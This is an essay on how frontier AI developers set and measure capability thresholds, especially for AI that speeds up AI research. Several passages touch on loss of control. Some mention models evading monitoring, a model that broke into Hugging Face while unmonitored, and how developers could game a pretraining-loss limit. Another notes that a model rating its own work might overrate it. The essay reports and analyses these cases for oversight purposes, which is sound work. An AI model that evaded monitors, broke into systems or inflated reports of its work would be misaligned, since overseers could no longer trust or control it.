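Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and set its capability thresholds there. The company would judge each new model mainly against those thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. Risk thresholds could play a larger direct role if the estimates become more reliable.

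Using risk models to set thresholds gives different dangers a common basis for comparison. Without it, a company might tolerate ten times as much expected harm from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing. Risk models can also show that a threshold is too strict, because an alarming capability may add little risk if few people want to misuse it or if defences are strong. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was.

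The company also has to decide how many scenarios a risk threshold covers. The US aerospace industry once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each 30 in a million. It replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. If the $50 million in the first example were split equally among five kinds of attack, each could add only $10 million, and the permitted success rate for the attack in that example would fall from 1.5% to 1.1%.

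Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform, but not determine, where a company sets a capability threshold. A company could keep a threshold that an estimate suggests is too lax if it had good reasons to think the estimate unreliable or if the capability brought large benefits. Some freedom of this kind is sensible while estimates are so poor, but it also lets a company ignore any estimate it dislikes. As one safeguard, they suggest that an estimate above the risk threshold should trigger a further step, such as notifying the board or a regulator, or running more thorough tests.

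A capability threshold set this way also needs updating when the world changes. If attempts in the first example rose from 10,000 to 20,000 a year for reasons unrelated to AI, the harm without the model would be $200 million. The $50 million tolerance would then allow a success rate of only 1.25%, so the threshold would have to move to a lower test score even though the tolerance and the model had not changed.

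## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers can't yet use risk models to set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. They can study records of past cybercrime, but no AI system has ever taken over the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The danger is also indirect. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress would worsen every kind of misuse, because defences against one model might not be ready before the next arrived. Developers might also understand each new model less well, and so be more likely to lose control of it.

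Companies have therefore set thresholds for how much AI progress must speed up before they act. Two of the three main thresholds contain a number, and all three are hard to measure.

### The wording at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model at this level requires stricter security.

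OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can fully automate AI research. A model meets this threshold if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

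Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Under the April 2026 wording (version 3.2), Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling for the threshold to be met. It must also be "plausible" that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic listed no change to this threshold in version 3.3.

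The threshold in version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, does not include a number. A model meets it if developers have used the model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

| | How much faster | Than what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Five times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
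| Anthropic | Twice | Progress without significant help from AI | Two years' progress in one year |
| Google | "Substantially" | "Historical rates" | Not stated |

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the gain made in a year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times as effective. At double the rate, the gain would be 9², or 81 times. At five times the rate, the figure OpenAI uses, it would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times.

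Anthropic also used to have a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later.

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can build evaluations that closely follow the danger, and self-improvement has been one of these categories since April 2025. But testing a model cannot produce the figure of one fifth, because it describes how fast a company's models improve over several months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, also omits the figure and describes its highest tier for loss of control in words, as a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex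 projects".

### How long a generation takes

To apply OpenAI's figure, an evaluator has to know how long a generation took in 2024. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, but it released o1 first as a preview and later in full.

| Start of the generation | Length | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 216 days | 43 days |
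| o1 for developers, 17 December 2024 | 120 days | 24 days |
| Implied by OpenAI's "just 4 weeks" | 140 days | 28 days |

The framework gives a figure, "just 4 weeks", but only as an example, and it matches neither pair of release dates. OpenAI may have used internal dates, since it published the framework the day before it released o3. A company that produced an equivalent improvement every 35 days would reach the threshold on the first reading but not on the other two.

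The step from o1 to o3 is otherwise a reasonable example of progress made mostly by people, because OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach even the High level for self-improvement.

It is harder to decide which later steps are equivalent to it. Version numbers don't settle the question, because companies choose them partly for marketing. Whether the step from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 was a generation depends on how much better the new model is, and at which tasks. "Several months" is also imprecise. At one generation every four weeks, three months would contain about three generations, and six months would contain six or seven. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the threshold unmeasurable for these reasons.

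### What caused the acceleration

Even a perfect measure of speed would not show why progress had sped up. Companies also improve their models by buying more chips, hiring more researchers and spending more on data. OpenAI's threshold requires the model to be "causing" the improvement, and Anthropic's requires comparing actual progress with the progress that would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

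Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index. The company then buys far more computing power, which alone would raise the gain to 24 points, and AI assistance raises it further to 32. Progress is 2.1 times as fast as before, but only 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Conversely, if progress would have slowed to 8 points because the easy improvements had run out, and AI kept it at 15, then AI nearly doubled the rate even though the yearly gain stayed the same.

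AI progress has already sped up once, and automated AI research probably did not cause it. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to December 2025, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development as late as February 2026, so AI is unlikely to explain a speedup that began almost two years earlier.

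Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for other possible causes of a jump in progress. If spending on computing power jumped at the same time, that is a likely cause. If scores on tests of AI research skills jumped too, AI assistance becomes more likely. But a company often increases its computing power and its AI's research skills at once, and outsiders rarely know how much computing power it uses for experiments.

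They also argue that an unexplained acceleration may justify extra safeguards because defenders have less time to prepare, whatever the cause. This is a good argument for a threshold on speed alone, but the cause still matters for predicting what happens next. An acceleration from buying chips ends when the money runs out, whereas one from AI may reinforce itself, because each better model helps to build the next. Anthropic's wording reflects this concern by referring to a trend that "could lead to even greater acceleration".

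### Confirmation comes late

OpenAI's threshold requires a rate of progress that lasts "several" months, so no one can confirm that a company has reached it until those months have passed. At five times the 2024 rate, the company would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress if "several" means three, or 30 months' worth if it means six.

Anthropic told investors that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might not notice a future one in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

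A leading indicator would give earlier warning. OpenAI calls its "superhuman research-scientist agent" a leading indicator, but the LessWrong post objects that this would be too late to prepare, because such an agent would already be better at AI research than the best humans. OpenAI's High level would come earlier, but reaching it only requires the company to tighten security.

The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would probably be reached sooner than a sustained fivefold acceleration, and it does not depend on what caused the progress. But evaluators could not apply it with METR's present tasks. Anterola and colleagues considered the same measure and rejected it because the best models could already complete nearly all the tasks by May 2026.

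### Testing for a break in the trend

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold that all three companies could share. A model would reach it by making AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. They chose five because they consider OpenAI's threshold the least demanding of the three, so a company that accepts its own threshold should accept this one too.

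They also show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers can represent the same amount of extra progress. Progress at *m* times the normal rate for *t* months produces (*m* − 1) × *t* months of extra progress. Anthropic's doubled rate for a year gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months, and OpenAI's fivefold rate for three months gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three and on using the same baseline for both.

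However, the thresholds are not interchangeable, even though they require equal amounts of extra progress. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, but would still not reach the shared threshold.

The test has three steps. Evaluators first measure progress, for which Anterola and colleagues recommend the Epoch index. The index can stay useful as individual benchmarks saturate, because Epoch can add harder ones. It can also detect an acceleration without covering every real-world skill, because this step only measures how fast capability changes.

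Evaluators then fit a trend to a company's past scores and take its slope, *r*₀, as the normal rate. They have to fix the period the trend covers, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If they kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise *r*₀ along with the results, and they might never find a break from the trend.

Finally, they compare the newest model with an earlier one. If *C*ₙ is the score of the company's *n*th frontier model and *t*ₙ its release date, the recent rate is

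*r*ₙ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁),

and the company has crossed the threshold if

*r*ₙ / *r*₀ ≥ 5 and *t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months.

When a company releases models more often than every three months, evaluators go back to the most recent model that is at least three months older than the new one.

Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate was 16.4 points a year, based on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 16 points and 357 days apart. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

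The scores were read off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong. Even if every score were out by one point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be only about 3.4.

The baseline is a much bigger weakness. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the period between them, from March 2024 to February 2025, falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch found. Epoch's figures imply a rate of only about 8 points a year before April 2024. Against that baseline, Mythos Preview's ratio would be about 5.5, enough to cross the threshold. (Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, so this is only an illustration.) Anterola and colleagues leave the choice of period open, although it could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

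Release dates can also affect the result. Suppose a company gained the necessary 30 points in 134 days but waited another 45 to release the new model. The ratio would fall from 5 to 3.7, even though the model was just as capable and staff could already use it for research. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model first became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. A company may also delay a release without intending to lower the ratio. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in late 2026 as part of a push for safer development, and such a pause would lower its measured rate.

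The test also detects acceleration late. A model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so any acceleration the model causes will appear only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues regard this delay as a reason for companies to accept the threshold as a minimum, but it is also a reason not to rely on the threshold for warning.

### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

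Anthropic has since announced that it has met its own threshold. In September 2026 it had found no sustained doubling, but it then warned in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The paper also reports that on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

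Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The words "observe or expect" allow this and also address the timing problem, since Anthropic did not have to wait for a year of doubled progress before acting.

The drawback of letting a forecast trigger a threshold is that outsiders can't check the decision. Two evaluators with the same test results could make different forecasts, so such a threshold is not measurable in the sense used here. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its forecast, such as the score it expects by a certain date, so that others could later see whether it was right.

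Some outside evidence is consistent with this. METR began an independent assessment of Anthropic that autumn. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises METR's November finding as models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Epoch's index shows no new acceleration. Using data to September 2026, Epoch estimates a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024, down from about 15 in its earlier estimate. This is consistent with METR's finding, because Epoch compares the best models with earlier ones, while METR compares progress with and without AI's help. AI could be making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Epoch's figure also covers the whole industry and includes only models that companies have announced.

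OpenAI describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) more cautiously. "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That is compatible with Anthropic's announcement, because AI can double the rate of progress while people still direct the research.

### Which signals could serve as indicators

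Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimates in its index that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the critic Nathan Calvin lists this figure among his concerns about the company. OpenAI instead counts effort. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026).

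| Signal | Latest figure | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 14 points a year | Lagging | Does not identify the cause |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Nearly twice as fast with AI | Lagging | Needs access to the company |
| Anthropic's index | 26% of research | Leading | Anthropic's own models do the rating |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | Leading | Counts effort, not results |

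The share of research done by AI can be converted into a rough speedup. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. With *s* at 26%, that is 1.35 times. A doubling would need 50%, and OpenAI's fivefold rate would need 80%. The estimate is rough because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and experiments may have to wait for computing power however fast the researchers are. Even so, the calculation gives a reason to set an alert at, say, 40% rather than at an arbitrary figure.

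Anthropic's index would therefore be the most promising leading indicator of the four if Claude models did not rate Claude's work. A model might overrate its own contribution, and a new version might interpret "leads" differently, which would change the index even if the research stayed the same. Outside raters could check a random sample of the tasks.

OpenAI's count is easier to verify but less useful. If an agent spends three days on work that a researcher throws away, the count rises by three workdays even though the work did not advance the research. The count could also rise simply because agents became cheaper to run.

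Epoch's index is the only one of the lagging signals that outsiders can follow without a company's permission, so it would work best as a public check on the companies' own claims. Companies would find it hard to dismiss a rise well above 15 points a year. A flat trend is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, for the reasons given above.

The companies' figures can't be compared because they measure different things. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement as part of international standards that governments could choose to adopt. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the proposal also includes rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review.

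Anthropic has adopted a measure that doesn't depend on any of these figures. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same post, he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

In OpenAI's example, AI has cut the time a generation takes from 140 days to 28, making progress five times as fast as normal. Adding a 14-day wait to each generation would bring it to 42 days, or 3.3 times the normal speed, and a 60-day wait would bring it to 88 days, or 1.6 times. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. But the wait applies to every new frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't first have to establish how fast progress is or what is causing it.

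## The case for precise thresholds and the case for flexible ones

Anyone with Anthropic's records could check its 14-day wait by counting the days. Most thresholds depend on how dangerous a model is, which is much harder to check, so a company has to choose how much to fix in advance. With a precise threshold, it fixes the test, the conditions and the cut-off before it has the results. With a flexible one, it describes the danger in words and later uses whatever evidence it has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

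SaferAI favours precision and gives companies credit for measurable thresholds when it scores their frameworks. Anthropic has preferred written arguments to fixed cut-offs for most dangers, and xAI now relies on overall judgement. OpenAI states its own thresholds mostly in words but has proposed numerical limits for the whole industry.

### The case for precision

Supporters of precise thresholds argue that outsiders can check them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. The survey invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them.

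Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they do not list this among the qualities that participants generally agreed on. The survey therefore supports measurable thresholds more clearly than numerical ones. It is weak evidence that thresholds are a good idea at all, because the researchers did not ask about this directly and acknowledge that their questions may have implied it.

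One reply is that precise wording doesn't give outsiders access to the results. xAI's refusal limit was precise, but xAI ran the test itself. Companies can fix this by giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Such evaluators could also review a flexible judgement, but they would have no agreed cut-off to compare it with.

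A second argument is that precise promises are harder to escape under commercial pressure. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to decide that the model's help to attackers is not "significant". Participants in the survey worried about such conflicts of interest and thought companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the April 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

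But companies can change the rules they set for themselves. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. xAI dropped its numerical limits. Clear rules did not prevent these changes, but they made them easy to see. If xAI had had a vague rule instead and begun to interpret it more generously, outsiders might never have noticed.

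The third argument, which OpenAI also makes, is that precise thresholds let people compare companies. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits so that developers could be cautious without falling behind rivals. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a scale for such limits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

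Pachocki's scale measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over *n* tokens, also called its pretraining loss, is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99). At about 0.76, or 47%, one of OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a loss limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

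However, companies measure loss on different text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief considers the companies' scores not directly comparable, and Pachocki lists the same problem himself. Two companies could both publish a loss of 0.76 for models of very different strength. That could mislead readers more than the word "significant" does, because readers already know that the word is vague.

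### The case for flexibility

Companies that prefer flexibility point out that tests go out of date, and so do numbers in laws. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less training compute than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The threshold therefore seems too high to cover many of the models it was meant to cover, although a company with even one model above it is still subject to the law.

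Verbal thresholds go out of date too. OpenAI said it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds are mostly verbal, because most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An outdated numerical threshold is at least easy to spot, since anyone can see that models now score 93% on Cybench.

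A published danger threshold also encourages companies to train their models to score below it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A company gains if its model fails the test but keeps the dangerous ability.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. One flaw, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises it, is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. As a simplified example, suppose the limit forbids a loss below 0.76, and a new model gives the right token a typical probability of 48%, for a loss of 0.73, which crosses the limit. The developer then makes the model slightly less confident in every prediction, so the typical probability falls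 to 46% and the loss rises to 0.78. The model is now within the limit but about as capable as before, because it still ranks the possible next tokens in the same order.

A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks for rewards. It makes models more capable without changing their pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks it may be more likely to make models depart from human intentions, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents.

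Secret test questions and several independent measures make thresholds harder to game. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would then have to distort all four measures. Flexible wording doesn't remove the temptation to cheat either, because a company can get the verdict it wants by weighing the evidence differently, without changing the model.

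Another argument for flexibility is that a wrong number leads to wrong decisions. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reports the comparison as follows.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

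A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. No other limit sorts these models correctly. Stopping both o1 and o3, the two most capable, would require a limit above 0.904, which would also stop GPT-4o, the least capable.

Both the calculations and the index come from a rival, but Pachocki concedes the main point, that loss does not capture the large gains from reasoning. A supporter of precision could answer that the mistake was choosing a poor indicator, and that Kaplan could expose it because OpenAI had published the numbers. If OpenAI had instead proposed to stop at "dangerously intelligent" models, nobody could have shown that the rule would stop the wrong model.

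The last argument is that judgement can use evidence no test captures. OpenAI based its August warning about Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on "expert assessments" as well as test results. Anthropic's experts found weaknesses in its models' scientific judgement that automated tests would have missed.

But judgement also failed badly that summer. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. It then adopted a firmer rule, requiring new monitoring for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff still have to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, but they now have a specific model to compare it with.

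### What happened when models came near the thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, two weeks after it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It said it separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry because of the collective action problem that arises if one developer pauses alone.

Advocates of precise thresholds and advocates of flexible ones can both cite this case. The old threshold was qualitative and needed replacing because Anthropic could no longer apply it with confidence, but Anthropic replaced it just as it began to matter. The new policy defined the threshold for AI research more specifically, as two years of progress in one year, but was less specific about when to reassess, since it dropped the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute required a new assessment.

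OpenAI has taken longer. By early December 2026, more than three months after announcing the rewrite, it had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework, so it is too early to tell whether the new thresholds will be more specific. The April 2025 version is still in force. OpenAI presented that version as a move to "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

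OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its framework, and so far the company has become more exact about its safeguards than about the level of danger that requires them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Some of its requirements are concrete. For example, the company believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. But the decision at each stage still depends on whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

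Two cases count against the claim that only precise thresholds bind companies. OpenAI paused work on Astra because it could not rule out that Astra met a threshold written in words, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research based on a forecast. However, both companies were under scrutiny. OpenAI acted within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, when misleading investors can be illegal. Neither case shows that flexible wording would bind a company without such scrutiny.

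### Telling a correction from a weakening

Revising a threshold is a justified correction if the company has evidence that the old one was set in the wrong place or no longer corresponded to the danger. Without such evidence, a revision that allows a model the old threshold would have stopped is a weakening. Outsiders can't tell a correction from a weakening if they see only the new text.

Anthropic reworded CB-2 a month before it released Mythos 5. The timing alone is weak evidence that the release prompted the change. If a company releases a major model every ten weeks, a revision on a random date has a 40% chance of falling in the four weeks before a release.

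A company could settle most of these doubts by publishing a short record with each revision:

- the old and new wording, and the date when work on the change began
- the test results it had by that date
- its verdict on each recent model under both wordings
- the evidence for the change
- objections from staff and outside reviewers

Comparing the verdicts under both wordings would show which models fall below the threshold only because of the change. If Mythos 5 was below both the old and new CB-2 thresholds, the rewording made no difference to its verdict. If it was above the old one, Anthropic would need strong evidence that a shortage of rare specialists is what holds back novel weapons. Google could run the same check by applying its revised biological alert to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which triggered the old one.

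Some revisions pass easily. One example is Anthropic's clarification of "two years of progress in one", which only settled an ambiguity.

SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. Also reporting whether a model crosses the threshold as previously worded would add little work, since the developer would already have the test results.

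### What the law rewards

SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer must explain "whether and how" it assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risks. Once a company publishes its framework, it must follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also bans materially misleading statements about the framework, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains.

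A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own safety promises can reward vague ones. A company that promises 59 test runs before every release breaks the law if it does 58, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing power, but its lawyers may still prefer the vaguer promise, because a proven violation also brings bad publicity and may help others sue.

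The chance of getting caught also depends on who checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A whistleblower can prove that a company did only 58 of 59 required test runs, but can only offer an opinion on whether its testing was appropriate.

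OpenAI's documents fit this pattern. The fivefold speed-up in AI progress appears in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", but not in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI may be keeping exact promises out of its legal documents, but the difference could also be innocent, since OpenAI notes that the two documents have different purposes and may define catastrophic risk differently.

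If a court agrees with California's case against OpenAI, a company could be liable for a general assurance as well as for an exact promise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

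The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. A company that considers tiers unsuitable for a particular risk can use other criteria. On an ordinary reading, a tier that a model reaches by completing a named test at least once would count as measurable. A tier defined by the model giving "significant" help probably would not, unless the company also specified how to measure it.

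Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules. If auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they, like California's attorney general, will find it hard to test conduct against the word "appropriate". They might still help by asking the company every year what it means by the word and noting when the answer changes.

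A legislature can also leave its own terms undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

California can still give companies less to gain from vague thresholds, without choosing the numbers itself. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state has yet to make. They describe SB 53 as combining flexibility with independent accountability, in that companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. The state could keep that approach and still require companies to specify the current tests, conditions and cut-off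 for each threshold, or to explain why they have none.

### Designs that combine the two

A threshold can combine precision and flexibility by having two layers. The upper layer is a written description of the danger that rarely changes, such as "the model can take over a typical company's network without human help". The lower layer is a dated list of tests and cut-offs. The December 2026 list might require at least one completion of the test The Last Ones in 59 runs, with 100 million tokens per run and a fixed harness.

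When a test in the lower layer saturates, the company replaces it and can carry the cut-off over by running older models on both tests. Suppose the old cut-off is 60%. If models that scored 55% and 65% on the old test score 10% and 20% on the new one, the matching cut-off is about 15%. This is approximate because the two tests measure slightly different skills. The company has to make this comparison before the old test saturates, because if all the models score 99% on it, the company can't work out which score on the new test matches 60% on the old one.

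A company could still weaken the threshold quietly by choosing easier cut-offs in the lower layer. To prevent this, it should publish each new cut-off before it tests the model concerned, and keep the old one in force until then. With those rules, the two-layer design resolves most of the objections on both sides, because outsiders can check each verdict and the company can replace an outdated test without rewriting the threshold. The design does not stop a company from training its models specifically to pass the current test.

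Another design sets a numerical minimum at which a model automatically gets stronger safeguards. Experts can also require those safeguards for a model below the minimum, but can't waive them for a model that reaches it. The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose could work this way. The table shows why it matters that experts can't overrule the test. It assumes that the test misses 20% of dangerous models, that the experts miss 30%, that each wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. All the figures are invented.

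| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Experts alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either can require safeguards | 6% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 44% | 1% |

A company that lets its experts dismiss a positive test is using the last rule, which misses more than twice as many dangerous models as the test alone. If either the test or the experts can require safeguards, the company misses fewer dangerous models but has more false alarms, which is worth accepting when a missed model does far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. The benefit shrinks if the experts mostly read the same test results, because they will make the same mistakes as the test.

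Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft federal law, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. This precise threshold protects the company by limiting when the government can block a model, but the department would still need a forecast of the harm to persuade the judge.

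A government could also set a common scale for every company. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards and require independent testing. The recommendations are not yet law, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature was due to return on 7 December. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposal for common limits does not specify who would enforce them.

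A common scale would stop companies from choosing convenient thresholds, and a company that stopped at a limit would know that its rivals had to stop there too. But a badly placed number would mislead everyone at once, and legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes. Participants in a survey by Schuett and colleagues generally opposed leaving thresholds to either governments or companies alone. A technical agency could set the numbers with outside advice and give each one an expiry date.

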